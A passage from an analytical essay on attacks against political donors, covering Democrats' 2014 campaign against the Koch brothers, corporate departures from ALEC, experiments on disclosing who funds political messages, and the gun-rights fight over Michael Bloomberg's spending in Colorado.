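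Many Democrats doubted this would work. Thomas Mills, a Democratic consultant quoted in Mediaite's *Are Some Democrats Trying to Quit the Koch Habit?*, wanted the party to attack Republican policies and candidates and leave the funders alone. The Democratic pollster Celinda Lake preferred to talk about the brothers' views on Social Security. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Is Harry Reid helpless against the Koch brothers' cash?* she described focus groups in which people called the brothers "Coke", "Coch" or "Whatever brothers". Her Republican colleague Ed Goeas said his own party had tried the same thing against George Soros for several election cycles, with little effect.

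### The national polls

Lake and Goeas ran the George Washington University Battleground poll of 1,000 likely voters from 16 to 20 March 2014 (Tarrance Group and Lake Research Partners, *Battleground 2014 (XLIV)*, 2014). Some 52% had never heard of the Koch brothers and 11% had no opinion of them. Another 13% had a favourable view and 25% an unfavourable one, which four-fifths of that last group held strongly. So the brothers made good villains for the minority who knew of them, which probably included most Democratic activists and donors.

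Reid had been making the speeches for only a few weeks by then. The NBC News/Wall Street Journal poll is the better test because it covered the Kochs in April and again from 8 to 12 October. Negative views rose from 21% to 27%, and in October 47% did not know the name. The conservative blog Power Line reported that this was only two points fewer than in April and concluded that the strategy had failed.

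Power Line also wrote that almost all the changes were within the margin of error. The six-point rise in negative views was an exception, since chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large between two polls of about 1,000 people. But some of the rise may reflect a difference in who was polled. According to the notes to the November questionnaire from NBC News/Wall Street Journal (2014), the April survey covered all adults and the October survey only registered voters, who tend to follow politics more closely. Because the share who didn't know the name barely fell, most of the increase must have come from people who already knew the brothers and had been neutral or favourable.

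Many people also knew the name before Reid took it up. In May 2013, as HuffPost noted, YouGov found that 55% of Americans had heard of the Kochs. Pollsters word the question differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but 55% in 2013 and 53% in October 2014 do not suggest that 250 attacks did much to raise the Kochs' national name recognition.

Another YouGov survey, *Only a third of Americans have strong feelings about the Koch brothers* (2014), found that 48% of liberals had a very unfavourable opinion of the brothers, compared with 25% of moderates. The gap is consistent with hardening, but a single survey can't show whether Reid caused it or whether it already existed.

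### What the Democrats' own polls said

Democratic strategists said the national figures missed the point because they were running the attack in a dozen or so states. Geoff Garin, a pollster who advised Reid's team, said that on average nearly 60% of the people his firm questioned recognised the Koch name and that negative views were in the high 30s, according to Daily Kos, a liberal site quoting Politico. His firm polls for Democratic candidates, party committees and super PACs. The Washington Examiner's *Koch name ID rises in states where it counts for Democrats* reported that recognition in Michigan rose from nearly half in May to 60% in July, but did not name the sponsor of those polls. In North Carolina, a September survey in Pollock and Hickerson's *Survey Results* (2014) found that 20% viewed the Kochs favourably and 40% unfavourably. It was published by the League of Conservation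 Voters, an environmental group that campaigns mostly for Democrats.

These figures are probably about right, even though they all came from one side. Campaigns are more likely to hold back bad polls than to invent good ones, and voters in the contested states saw both the Koch groups' advertisements and the Democratic replies.

The claims that the Koch name hurt Republican candidates are much weaker. Steyer's group circulated a memo by its adviser Chris Lehane, who drew on research by three Democratic polling firms and a data company. In the memo, the Kochs' net rating was minus 14 points in Colorado and minus 23 in Michigan. In Iowa, 71% of voters said they would be "less likely" to support a candidate the brothers were "bankrolling". The wording largely prompts that answer, and people who would never have voted Republican could give it too. Joni Ernst, the Republican targeted by the Iowa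 question, won by eight points.

David Brock, founder of the Democratic super PAC American Bridge, reported that only two of 46 people in focus groups reacted positively or had mixed feelings about the Kochs' positions on education, health care, wages and jobs. But they were reacting to the positions, so the result supports Lake's advice to talk about policy at least as well as it supports Reid's. Garin also said that viewers discounted the Koch groups' advertisements once they knew who was behind them, an idea that researchers have tested in experiments.

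House Majority PAC, another Democratic super PAC, claimed in April to have proof that attacking the brothers worked. Walter (2014), in *Can Democrats Win On Koch Attacks?*, asked whether the effect would last once the campaign was about an unpopular president and an unpopular health law. The advertisements had run months before most voters were paying attention and had faced little competition.

### The 2014 Senate elections

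Republicans gained nine seats and took control of the Senate. The table covers seven states where Democrats used the attack and the Koch network advertised heavily. The advertising figures come from the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation. It counted more than 43,900 television advertisements by six Koch-connected nonprofits up to the end of August, nearly one in ten of those in that year's Senate races. The 2012 margins for most states come from Democracy Corps (2014), a Democratic polling group.

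| State | Democrat | 2012 presidential margin | Koch-network advertisements | Result for the Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Mark Begich | Romney +14.0 | 3,600 | Lost |
| Arkansas | Mark Pryor | Romney +23.6 | 4,700 | Lost |
| Colorado | Mark Udall | Obama +4.7 | 4,600 | Lost |
| Iowa | Bruce Braley | Obama +5.6 | 5,800 | Lost |
| Louisiana | Mary Landrieu | Romney +17.2 | 6,900 | Lost |
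| Michigan | Gary Peters | Obama +9.5 | 4,900 | Won |
| North Carolina | Kay Hagan | Romney +2.0 | 8,600 | Lost |

After the election, an opinion writer at the Washington Examiner listed the losers and called the strategy a miserable failure. The list left out Peters, who had said that summer that he felt he was running against the Koch brothers more than against his opponent. Peters won easily, but he was running in the most Democratic state in the table, so his win is no better evidence about the attack than Pryor's defeat in Arkansas.

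The president's party nearly always loses seats in a midterm, and 2014 was a bad year even by that standard. In the October NBC/Wall Street Journal poll, 42% of voters approved of Obama's performance and 52% disapproved. ABC News' *The Poll That Has Democrats Sweating* (2014) noted that his approval matched George W. Bush's before the 2006 midterms, when Republicans lost 30 seats. Four of the seven states in the table had voted for Mitt Romney, the Republican presidential candidate, in 2012. There were also local causes, such as a recording that came out in Iowa in which Braley belittled the state's popular Republican senator, Charles Grassley, as a farmer who had never gone to law school.

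Democrats used the attack in nearly every close race, so there is no similar state without it to compare. The Kochs' own advertising was heaviest in the same places and would have helped Republicans. The attack could have lost the Democrats votes, or gained them a point or two in races they still lost.

The evidence on turnout is a little better. About two weeks before the vote, Pew Research Center (2014) found that 77% of Republican voters and 70% of Democratic voters said they would definitely vote. In an NBC/Wall Street Journal poll after the election, registered voters who had stayed at home preferred Democrats for the House by 50% to 40%, whereas those who did vote had favoured Republicans by 47% to 44%. Many of the people Reid hoped to stir up evidently didn't vote, though we can't know how many more would have stayed at home without him.

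The attack also did not lead to any limit on political spending. Reid backed a constitutional amendment that would have let Congress cap it, but in September 2014 the amendment got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the number needed to end debate.

Voters' views on money in politics hardly changed. In that November poll, 79% thought it was bad for the country that outside groups had outspent the candidates on television in some races, and 56% agreed that the economic and political systems were stacked against people like them, compared with 55% in April. Democrats had picked a grievance that most Americans already shared, but very few Americans connected it with the Koch brothers or with the Republican on their ballot.

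### The companies that left ALEC

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) is a charity in which state legislators and company representatives draft model bills for the legislators to introduce in their home states. Koch Industries was a long-standing member and funder. In July 2011 the Center for Media and Democracy, a watchdog group in Wisconsin, published more than 800 leaked model bills. Color of Change, a civil-rights group, then began asking companies with well-known brands to leave ALEC, at first over voter ID laws.

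The campaign got much further after February 2012, when a neighbourhood-watch volunteer in Florida shot and killed Trayvon Martin, an unarmed black 17-year-old. Public anger turned to the state's "stand your ground" law, which widened the right to kill in self-defence. ALEC had adopted a version of it as a model bill, and more than 20 states had similar laws.

Coca-Cola left in early April, within hours of a public appeal from Color of Change. PepsiCo, Kraft, McDonald's and Wendy's soon confirmed that they had left or were leaving, and Walmart followed in May. The Gates Foundation said it would make no more grants to ALEC. On 17 April ALEC closed the task force that had handled its gun and voting bills. Internal papers that the Guardian published in December 2013 showed that ALEC had lost more than 60 corporate members and almost 400 legislators in about two years, and that its income in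 the first half of 2013 was more than a third below its projection. ALEC had a plan to win companies back, called the Prodigal Son Project.

Color of Change got companies to leave ALEC without persuading the public of much about the group, which most people had never heard of. It needed only to worry a few dozen executives, most of whom valued membership too little to accept a week of bad publicity. Coca-Cola said it had joined to oppose taxes on food and drinks, and that other issues had no bearing on its business. The evidence was also simple, consisting of a list of members and a published bill. Koch Industries stayed. It had no outside shareholders to placate, and its politics were already well known.

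The companies' departure did not change the laws. Florida kept "stand your ground" and strengthened it in 2017, and ALEC went on writing bills about taxes, energy and unions. Google left ALEC in 2014 over climate change, and BP and Shell left later.

### The agreements at George Mason

The best evidence that Koch money bought control came from universities. The Center for Public Integrity reported on documents in which the Charles Koch Foundation sought a say in hiring at Florida State University in return for millions of dollars. Florida State revised its agreement with the foundation in 2013, after a faculty review criticised it.

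George Mason University, a public university in Virginia, had received tens of millions of dollars from the foundation. Students there asked to see the gift agreements, and in 2017 their group, Transparent GMU, sued. In April 2018 the university released a set of agreements signed between 2003 and 2011, which paid for professors' posts, several with Koch money. Donors could name some members of the committees that proposed candidates and of the boards that later reviewed the professors' work. Ángel Cabrera, the university's president, had defended its gifts in general terms a few weeks earlier. After the release, he said the university had kept the final decision on appointments, but he told his staff that the terms fell short of the academic independence he expected.

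These signed grant terms are the kind of evidence that Mayer's critics could say she lacked. A donor who helps choose and review a department's staff has some control over what the department will say. The terms do not show that any professor changed a conclusion to suit a donor, and economists who shared the Kochs' views may well have got the jobs anyway.

Cabrera ordered a review of the university's other gifts, and the university tightened its rules for accepting them. The Koch foundation said it would publish its future multi-year agreements with universities. The students lost their lawsuit because the courts held that the separate foundation that handled the gifts was a private body not covered by Virginia's public-records law. The state legislature partly addressed this in 2020 by making the terms of gifts that direct academic decisions available through records requests. Koch giving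 to universities continued throughout.

### The network's new name

In May 2019 the Koch donor network renamed itself Stand Together, previously the name of its anti-poverty charity. By then much of the network's publicity was about prison reform, drug addiction and immigration. In 2018 it had refused to back the Republican Senate candidate in North Dakota, and in January 2019 it said it would stay out of the 2020 presidential race, as it had in 2016. In the summer of 2019 Charles Koch's foundation and George Soros's Open Society Foundations both helped start the Quincy Institute, a think tank that opposes American military intervention abroad.

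Some evidence suggests that the attacks influenced how the network presented itself. Koch Industries began a national television campaign about its workers and products in June 2014, three months after Reid's "addicted to Koch" speech. The same month Richard Fink, Charles Koch's chief political strategist, told donors at a private retreat that they had to win over the middle third of the public, who suspected that business people wanted less regulation only to make more money. Someone leaked a recording of his speech. Joni Ernst had praised the network at the same retreat, and Democrats used a recording of her remarks against her in Iowa.

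But Fink's worry had more to do with business people's motives than with anything Reid had said. Mayer, who wrote about the rebranding in 2016, traced the rethink to the network's defeats in 2012. The policy changes have other explanations. Charles Koch's interest in criminal justice went back to a federal prosecution of his company in Texas in 2000, and he disagreed with President Trump on trade and immigration. In 2020 he said publicly that the network's partisanship had been a mistake because of the division it had caused. Americans for Prosperity's super PAC still spent most of its money that year on Republicans.

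## What experiments show about naming the funder, 1994 to 2025

Geoff Garin, the pollster who advised Harry Reid, believed that viewers discounted the Koch groups' advertisements once they knew who was behind them. Researchers can test that idea by showing the same message to two random groups, naming the funder to only one, and comparing their answers. The difference measures the effect of a funding cue, which is information about who paid for a message that people use as a shortcut for judging it. Most of the experiments suggest that Garin was partly right. A funding cue often hurts the sponsor's side among people who know little else about the candidate or law in question, but much of the effect can disappear once they know the candidate's party or what the law would do.

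### Voters who knew only where the insurers stood

In November 1988 Californians voted on five rival ballot measures on insurance reform. Premiums were high and rising fast, and the legislature had failed to agree on a solution. Proposition 104 would have introduced no-fault car insurance, in which each driver's own insurer pays for injuries whoever caused the crash. Proposition 103, backed by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, promised discounts to good drivers. Three of the five would have capped lawyers' fees. Insurers spent more than $65 million on the campaigns, trial lawyers about $15 million and consumer activists about $2 million.

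Few voters could have mastered all of that. Lupia (1994, *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*) surveyed voters as they left the polls and compared those who knew the measures well, those who knew little about them but could say where the insurance industry or the trial lawyers stood, and those who knew neither. Badly informed voters who knew an industry's position voted more like the well-informed than like other badly informed voters. Only Proposition 103 passed, despite the insurers' spending.

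The result comes from a survey, not an experiment, so people who knew the insurers' position may have differed from the rest in other ways. Primo also points out in *Information at the Margin* (2013) that the five campaigns got so much publicity that voters hardly needed disclosure laws to learn what the insurers wanted.

Lupia later worked out with the political scientist Mathew McCubbins when a listener should believe a speaker. *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia 2004) sets out the argument as a game. A speaker, who may lie, tells a voter that a proposal is better or worse than the status quo. In the basic game, he can persuade her only if she thinks it more likely than not that he wants the same outcome as she does, and thinks he may know something she doesn't.

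Suppose a voter has no initial leaning, is sure that the speaker is an expert, and thinks he shares her interests with probability *c*. He tells the truth if he shares her interests and lies if his are opposed, so when he says the proposal is better, she should believe it is better with probability *c*. If *c* is 0.8, his statement raises her belief from 50% to 80%. If a donor attack lowers *c* to 0.6, his statement raises it only to 60%, and at 0.5 it doesn't change her belief.

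Even without trust, a voter can learn from a speaker she dislikes if the speaker faces a penalty for lying or if someone is likely to check the claim. Attacking the funder should therefore do less damage to a claim that people can verify. Voters can also learn from how much a speaker spends. An insurer that spends millions on a measure has shown that it expects to gain or lose a great deal, and a voter who distrusts insurers can use that information to vote the other way.

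Lupia and McCubbins also tried real names. In a telephone experiment, they asked 1,464 people about spending money on more prisons. They told four-fifths of them that a talk show host, either the conservative Rush Limbaugh or the liberal Phil Donahue, supported or opposed it, and mentioned no host to the rest. They concluded that people followed a host if they thought he knew the subject and usually agreed with them, and that a shared ideology mattered mainly because it affected those two judgments. A famous name can therefore persuade some people and not others, which matters for donors as well known as George Soros.

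### Attack advertisements from groups nobody knows

Super PACs and political nonprofits often have uninformative names. In an experiment published in 2012, researchers showed students and other adults equivalent advertisements from a race between two invented candidates. They changed only the sponsor named at the end, which was a candidate, the National Rifle Association (NRA) or an invented group called Citizens for a Safer America. The invented group's version persuaded people most, apparently because viewers found an unknown sponsor more credible. According to *Ads and Editorials* (Lesenyie 2024), the invented group's version did as well as the NRA's even among people who liked the NRA.

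An unknown group therefore starts with an advantage that a donor attack could take away. Dowling and Wichowsky (2013), in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, showed people an attack advertisement from an unknown group and varied how much they learned about the interests behind it. Participants who learned who the donors were supported the attacked candidate more. The effect seemed to depend partly on how the researchers presented the information.

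Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, added a comparison between rich and ordinary donors. Participants saw a fictional attack ad from either a candidate or an unknown group, and some learned from a news report or a notice in the ad whether the group relied on small or large donors. The group's ad was more effective than the candidate's among participants who learned nothing about the donors, but only equally effective among those who did. A group with small donors did no better than one with large donors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that calling donors billionaires is what matters. In this experiment, disclosure seems to have made the group's ad less effective by ending its anonymity, whoever its donors were.

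Both teams then worked together to test the sponsor notices on advertisements. Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, paid 2,020 people 40 cents each to read about an invented state senate race and watch a professionally made advertisement attacking the incumbent, Mike Erickson. Some saw a standard notice naming the sponsor, a made-up group called USA Forward. Others saw a notice that also said the group did not disclose its donors, or one that listed its top donors, who had given between $1.1 million and $3 million each. Other groups saw a notice from Erickson's opponent or no notice at all.

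Erickson lost more than one point on a five-point favourability scale in every group, and only 16% of participants said they would vote for him. Listing the top donors reduced the damage to roughly what it was when his opponent sponsored the advertisement. However, the difference in favourability between the donor list and no notice was small enough to be due to chance. Admitting that the group hid its donors did not help Erickson, and participants who saw the donor list were reliably more likely to say they would vote for him than those who saw that admission.

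The researchers concluded that a notice listing top donors, like the one Massachusetts requires, may be a worthwhile reform. Their results support this only weakly, but the test also made it hard for a funding cue to have an effect. The advertisement accused Erickson of serving special interests, which may have made every viewer think of outside money. The donors' names were invented, too, so no viewer could have already disliked them.

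These experiments do not support the idea that secrecy itself puts voters off. Dark money is more likely to hurt a cause when somebody finds the donor and tells people why that donor matters, as the lawyers did with the tobacco companies.

### How party and policy swamp the cue

Swamping happens when a funding cue loses its effect once people also know the party or policy involved. In the clearest test, 390 adults from American states that allow citizens to put laws on the ballot chose repeatedly between two invented candidates for governor. This design, called a conjoint experiment, varies the candidates' features randomly and independently, so researchers can estimate how much each one adds to a candidate's chance of being picked.

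Every participant saw how much each candidate had raised, the average donation, the share from the largest donor, that donor's type, and whether most of the money came from inside the state. The half who saw nothing else avoided candidates who had large average donations, relied heavily on one donor, or got most of their money from out of state. Union money helped candidates and corporate money hurt them, though the sample had three times as many Democrats as Republicans.

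The other half also saw each candidate's party, ideology and previous experience. Among them, the only funding effect distinguishable from zero was that of in-state money, which was about a third as large as in the first group. The boost from union money was about a tenth as large.

The same people also voted on four ballot measures: a higher minimum wage, a carbon tax, legal marijuana and a bond to pay for sewage works. People mostly had a view on the policy already, and only the in-state cue made a reliable difference overall, even though ballot measures carry no party label to guide voters. The sewage bond was a partial exception, since support rose when a campaign had raised a lot of money or had a low average donation. Few people have strong feelings about sewage bonds, so the funding information was probably more useful to them there.

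The cues may have kept their effect only when they told people something new. Union money suggests that a candidate is a Democrat, which adds almost nothing once voters can read his party on the screen. Out-of-state money doesn't reveal a party, and in the version without party labels it put off Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. So party loyalty may weaken attacks on out-of-state money less than it weakens other donor attacks.

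Earlier, in October 2010, Primo had tested how much disclosure adds to what voters learn from other sources. He asked 1,066 registered voters in Florida about an invented ballot measure that would have stopped businesses from deducting the wages of unauthorised immigrants from their taxable income. One randomly chosen group voted straight away. The others could first read newspaper articles, a voter guide and advertisements, but only some of them received material that included information from campaign finance disclosure. Primo found that disclosure did very little to help people identify where interest groups stood.

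The Institute for Justice, which brings lawsuits against disclosure laws, paid for Primo's survey, and he presented the results as an expert witness. Those ties are a reason to read the survey closely, but he assigned participants at random and published the design. The more important limit is that he mainly tested whether people could match groups to positions. Voters may already know that a company opposes a tax and still react when they hear that it spent $20 million fighting the tax.

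Primo has since made a similar objection to experiments that favour limits on political money. An expert report in a lawsuit over a Maine law that caps gifts to super PACs (Primo 2025) criticises surveys that tell people only that corporations in an imaginary state are trying to buy corrupt politicians. People who know nothing else about the state will naturally want less money in its politics. The same criticism applies to many of the experiments that find large funding effects, including the half of the conjoint experiment that left out party.

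In 2021, Cheryl Boudreau and Scott MacKenzie found that information about donors substantially affected support for ballot measures, but only among voters who knew a lot about politics. This seems to contradict Lupia, who found that the shortcut helped badly informed voters. The two findings may be compatible, because Lupia's badly informed voters already knew where the insurers or trial lawyers stood, and a donor's name doesn't help voters who don't know who he is or what he wants. About half of American voters did not know the Koch name in 2014. So the voters most open to a shortcut are often the least able to use a donor's name, unless the attacker also explains who he is.

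### An illustration in log-odds

The same cue can move one voter a lot and another hardly at all, as this example with invented numbers shows. A voter's odds of supporting a measure are the chance that she supports it divided by the chance that she doesn't, so a voter with an 80% chance of supporting it has odds of four to one. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. On this scale, the effects of separate pieces of information add up.

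Suppose that learning about a measure's billionaire backer lowers every voter's log-odds of supporting it by 0.5. An undecided voter goes from 0 to −0.5, so her probability of support falls from 50% to 38%. A committed supporter goes from 2.94 to 2.44, so hers falls from 95% to 92%. The same change in log-odds lowers support by 12 points in one voter and 3 in the other.

Party and policy can greatly reduce the effect of a funding cue by pushing most people towards the ends of the scale before they hear about the money. This could explain why the effect of in-state money fell to about a third, but it less easily explains why the effect of union money fell to a tenth. People probably also stopped using the union cue once it duplicated what they already knew.

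Hardening needs a cue that means opposite things to different people. Suppose 60% of a donor's friends and 40% of his opponents support a measure. If naming him raises the log-odds of support by 0.5 among his friends and lowers them by 0.5 among his opponents, support rises to 71% among friends and falls to 29% among opponents. The gap grows from 20 points to 42, but if the two groups are the same size, average support stays at 50%. An experiment that reported only the average would appear to show that naming the donor had no effect.

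Most of the advertising experiments can't detect hardening because they use invented donors, who have no existing supporters or opponents. They can test whether money from a stranger makes people suspicious. Naming a donor who already divides the parties is a different treatment, and none of these advertising and conjoint experiments named Soros or Koch.

### Funding and a candidate's party

*Experimental Evidence on the Relationship Between Candidate Funding Sources and Voter Evaluations* (Dowling and Miller, 2017) contains real data similar to the example. In October 2010, Dowling and Miller described an invented congressional candidate to 756 Americans, varying his party and how he was paying for his campaign. Participants rated how likely they were to vote for him from 0 to 100. The *Supplementary Material* gives these averages for people who shared the candidate's party and people who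 belonged to the other one.

| Main source of the candidate's money | Same party | Other party | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual citizens | 73.8 | 33.2 | 40.6 |
| Individual citizens and interest groups | 67.7 | 25.9 | 41.8 |
| Money he inherited | 60.0 | 35.2 | 24.8 |
| Money he made in business | 69.6 | 23.2 | 46.4 |

Adding interest groups to the list of donors lowered the candidate's rating by about six points in his own party and seven in the other, so the gap between the parties barely changed. People who weren't told his party also rated him about seven points lower. The overall drop was nearly eight points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. This looks like a small case of discrediting. It also counts against swamping, because showing the party did not shrink the effect.

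The question format probably explains some of the disagreement with the conjoint experiment. A funding cue can lower a Republican's rating of a Republican candidate from 74 to 68 without making her consider voting for someone else. If she has to choose between him and a Democrat, she will nearly always pick the Republican, and the six-point drop will not appear in the results. Elections are forced choices, so a survey that asks about one candidate at a time will probably overstate how much a funding cue changes votes.

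The bottom two rows look more like hardening. A candidate with a self-made fortune scored almost 10 points higher among his own party than one with inherited money, and 12 points lower among the other party. The gap between the parties grew from about 25 points to 46, while the midpoint between them moved by little more than one. But each of those averages rests on only about 50 people, and the 10-point gain could be chance. On a broader index of how people judged the candidate, the other party rated the two kinds of candidate almost the same. The paper emphasizes only that business money does better than inherited money among voters of the candidate's own party.

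Their larger experiment, with 1,463 people recruited online in early 2012, found that interest-group money reduced support for a candidate among members of both parties. This time the candidate had raised $1.3 million, and some participants learned that $700,000 of it had come from interest groups. On a seven-point scale of voting intention, those in his own party rated him about a third of a point lower than people who heard nothing about the sources, and those in the other party rated him about six-tenths lower. Party mattered more, since the two groups were 1.2 points apart even without any mention of interest groups.

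The cue changed what people thought of the candidate much more than how they intended to vote. Members of his own party moved almost a full point towards believing he would serve special interests, about three times the change in their voting intention. Many evidently believed the charge but were still inclined to vote for him.

### Disliking the donor and keeping the policy

An attack on a donor could also fail because people stop admiring the donor but don't change their minds about the policy. *Billionaire Superstar* (Perez-Truglia and Yusof 2024) gives some idea of how loosely opinions of a billionaire and opinions on policy are connected. The researchers told 9,013 Americans about one of five billionaires (Michael Bloomberg, Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Bill Gates or Mark Zuckerberg) and asked what the top federal income tax rate should be for people earning more than $10 million a year. People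 who weren't told about a billionaire chose 42.5% on average.

The researchers tried four kinds of information. Some participants learned that luck, or something else besides honest hard work, had played a large part in the man's fortune. This sharply reduced their admiration for him but had almost no effect on the tax rate they wanted. A picture and description of one of his luxurious homes raised the rate participants wanted by 2 points. A comparison of his earnings with an average American's raised it by 1.9 points, but that effect had disappeared a month later.

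The oddest result came from telling people that billionaires pay an average tax rate of 16%, compared with 21% for a typical American. People who were told this became more likely to think that billionaires' taxes were unfairly low, but the rate they chose fell by 3.9 points. Perez-Truglia and Yusof suggest that people don't like to go far above the current rate, so learning that the current rate is low led them to choose a lower one. The researchers had asked 81 experts, mostly professors, to predict the results, and on average they expected each kind of information to raise the rate by between 5 and 10 points.

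This experiment did not test donor attacks directly, because the policy was a tax on billionaires, not something they were paying to promote. It is still a useful warning to campaigners. All four kinds of information changed the belief they were meant to change, and people reacted with mostly negative emotions. Anyone who judged the information by how angry it made people at the billionaire would have thought it worked, but support for the policy barely moved or went the wrong way.

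Attacks on a scientist's motives seem to carry over more easily to his claims. In two experiments that Ralph Barnes and colleagues published in PLOS ONE in 2018, 439 college students and 199 other adults read a series of scientific claims. Some claims came with criticism of the evidence, and others with an accusation against the scientist, such as a conflict of interest. The personal accusations lowered belief in the claims about as much as the criticism of the evidence did. Accusing a scientist of a conflict of interest also seemed to lower belief as much as accusing him of outright fraud.

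The contrast makes sense if people take scientific claims on trust but feel able to judge a minimum wage for themselves. An attack on a donor should therefore do more damage to an expert's warning about a risk than to a campaign for a familiar policy. The size of the effect is harder to guess in a real dispute, where other scientists would defend the claim.

### What a survey can't show about a long campaign

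In most of these experiments, people get one message about funding and answer questions a few minutes later, whereas in a real campaign they hear from both sides for months. Lesenyie tried to reproduce some of this competition in an experiment with 327 students at a public university in the western United States, using three real California ballot measures. Some students read a newspaper editorial before watching an advertisement that argued the other way. The advertisement either named no sponsor or ended with the name of a group that similar students trusted, such as the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation.

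One experiment showed students an advertisement against Proposition 16, which would have made it harder for local governments to set up their own electricity suppliers. Among students who had not seen an editorial in favour of the measure, support was 24% or 25% whether or not the advertisement named the Sierra Club as its sponsor. Among those who had seen the editorial, support was 51% when the advertisement named no sponsor and 33% when it named the Sierra Club, so naming a trusted funder lowered support by 18 points.

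On the other two measures, one about votes on state fees and the other about labels on genetically modified food, naming a trusted group did not overcome the editorial at all. The students were mostly liberal Democrats and the researcher had picked funders they would respect, so conditions were unusually favorable, yet naming the funder worked on only one of the three measures. The experiment tested funders who help a cause, not ones who embarrass it, but it shows how much the effect of naming a funder can depend on what people have already read.

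Perez-Truglia and Yusof surveyed their participants again a month later and found that most of the effects had fallen to about half their original size. If a donor attack fades at that rate, a four-point drop in a measure's support in September would shrink to about two points in October and one by early November, unless the campaign repeated the attack. Repetition might sustain or even increase the effect, as advertisers hope, but it could also bore people or give the donor time to reply. The experiments covered here don't settle this, because none repeats an attack for months.

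Survey participants also have to read what the researcher shows them, but voters don't. If learning about a funder lowers a candidate's support by eight points among those who hear of it, and only half the electorate hears, the loss is four points overall. Reid's 250 attacks on the Kochs hardly changed the share of Americans who knew the Kochs' name, which suggests that real campaigns often introduce a funder to far less than half the electorate.

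The people who do hear may also withdraw. Levine and Stiles (2016), in *Does rhetoric about political inequality reduce citizen engagement?*, tested this outside a survey with a nonprofit that runs a voter registration website. In June 2016 they bought Google advertisements that appeared when Americans searched for how to register. The nonprofit's best advertisement said that registering was quick, easy and free. Replacing that line with "Wealthy Buying Elections" cut the share of people who clicked from 7.3% to 3.9%, and "The System is Rigged" had nearly as large an effect. "Be Heard this Election" did as well as the original, so dropping the word "easy" does not fully explain the loss.

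The advertisements named no donor and were designed to get clicks, not votes, and people who ignored them could still have registered through another link. But the finding casts doubt on the theory that attacks on rich donors rally a party's supporters. Democrats wanted the Koch speeches to bring out voters in 2014, and a message that billionaires are buying the election may lead some of those voters to think voting isn't worthwhile.

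Finally, the participants in these experiments were ordinary members of the public, but a cause may depend more on a few dozen people who never take surveys. Experiments on voters would not have predicted how quickly Coca-Cola left ALEC, for example.

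## Bloomberg on guns, 2006 to 2026: the outsider charge in recalls and ballot measures

Out-of-state money was one of the few facts about a candidate's funding that still affected voters in the experiments after they learned the candidate's party. Gun-rights groups spent more than a decade attacking Michael Bloomberg's campaigns in Colorado, Nevada, Maine and elsewhere as the work of an outsider. The charge gave gun owners someone to campaign against, made a Democratic governor wary and may have decided one or two close votes. But it did not deter Bloomberg, and Democratic states kept passing the laws he wanted.

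### From the mayors to Everytown

Bloomberg and Thomas Menino, the mayor of Boston, founded Mayors Against Illegal Guns in 2006 with 15 members. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. The next day Shannon Watts, a mother in Indiana, started a Facebook group that became Moms Demand Action. When the two groups merged in March 2014, the mayors' coalition had more than 1,000 mayors, according to Everytown for Gun Safety's *Mayors Against Illegal Guns and Moms Demand Action to Join Forces* (2014). They launched Everytown for Gun Safety the next month, and Bloomberg pledged up to $50 million for that year. ABC News' *Can $50 Million Buy Michael Bloomberg Gun Control?* (2014) lists Everytown's goals as expanding background checks and getting a million gun-control supporters to vote that November.

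Bloomberg had no obvious way to profit from gun laws, and he announced his gifts, so his opponents had no hidden sponsor to expose. They could still call the movement fake. *Michael Bloomberg Will Haunt You In The Afterlife* (2014), an article in the NRA magazine American Rifleman, described Everytown as "AstroTurf" run by consultants and contrasted it with the NRA's five million dues-paying members. The comparison was partly fair, since Everytown's 1.5 million "supporters" had not paid dues and Bloomberg supplied much of its budget. But Watts had started her group before she had his money, and her volunteers had their own reasons for joining.

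The remaining charge was that he was an outsider who wanted to run other people's lives, and Bloomberg helped his opponents make it. In July 2014 he said he didn't think there were roads in the Colorado communities that had recalled two state senators over gun laws. One of those communities was Colorado Springs, which has more than 400,000 people.

The NRA used the insult in an advertisement that August. It showed pictures of rural America while the narrator called Bloomberg a "billionaire, elitist, hypocrite" who was after "your snack foods, your soda, and most of all, your guns", according to CBS News' *New NRA ad campaign targets Michael Bloomberg*. The soda line referred to his attempt as mayor to ban large sugary drinks. The ad ended by telling him to keep his politics in New York. NRA-ILA's *National Rifle Association Launches Second Round of Advertising in Anti-Bloomberg Campaign*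 (2014) put spending on the first round at $500,000 and the whole campaign at more than $2 million. The second advertisement featured Kimberly Weeks, a survivor of violent crime from Colorado.

Bloomberg's side used the same tactic. In response to the first advertisement, his spokesman, Stu Loeser, boasted that they had defeated several candidates by linking them to the NRA.

### The Colorado recalls

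The NRA had already used the charge in Colorado. On 20 March 2013, eight months after a gunman killed 12 people in a cinema in Aurora, Governor John Hickenlooper signed three gun bills that extended background checks to private and online sales, made buyers pay for the checks and limited magazines to 15 rounds. Gun owners began collecting signatures to recall legislators who had voted for the bills. In Pueblo, an old steel town with strong unions, three plumbers started the drive against Senator Angela Giron. In Colorado Springs, two political novices led the drive against John Morse, the president of the Senate.

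Both sides made the outsider charge on the ballot itself, where Colorado prints a statement from each. The recall's sponsors wrote that Morse had "taken direction from national organizations", and Morse asked voters to say no to "out-of-state billionaires and extremists", according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Official Ballot for El Paso County, Colorado* (2013). The sponsors named the Brady Campaign, an older gun-control group in Washington, but not Bloomberg. The NRA's advertisements named Bloomberg and presented the laws as his.

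Each side could fairly accuse the other of relying on outside money. Sunlight Foundation's *Did guns beat money in Colorado recalls?* (2013) found that 79% of the reported money defending the senators came from outside Colorado, and less than 1% came from donors of $50 or less. Bloomberg gave $350,000 and Eli Broad, a Californian philanthropist, gave $250,000. But about two-thirds of the money supporting the recalls came from the NRA's national office.

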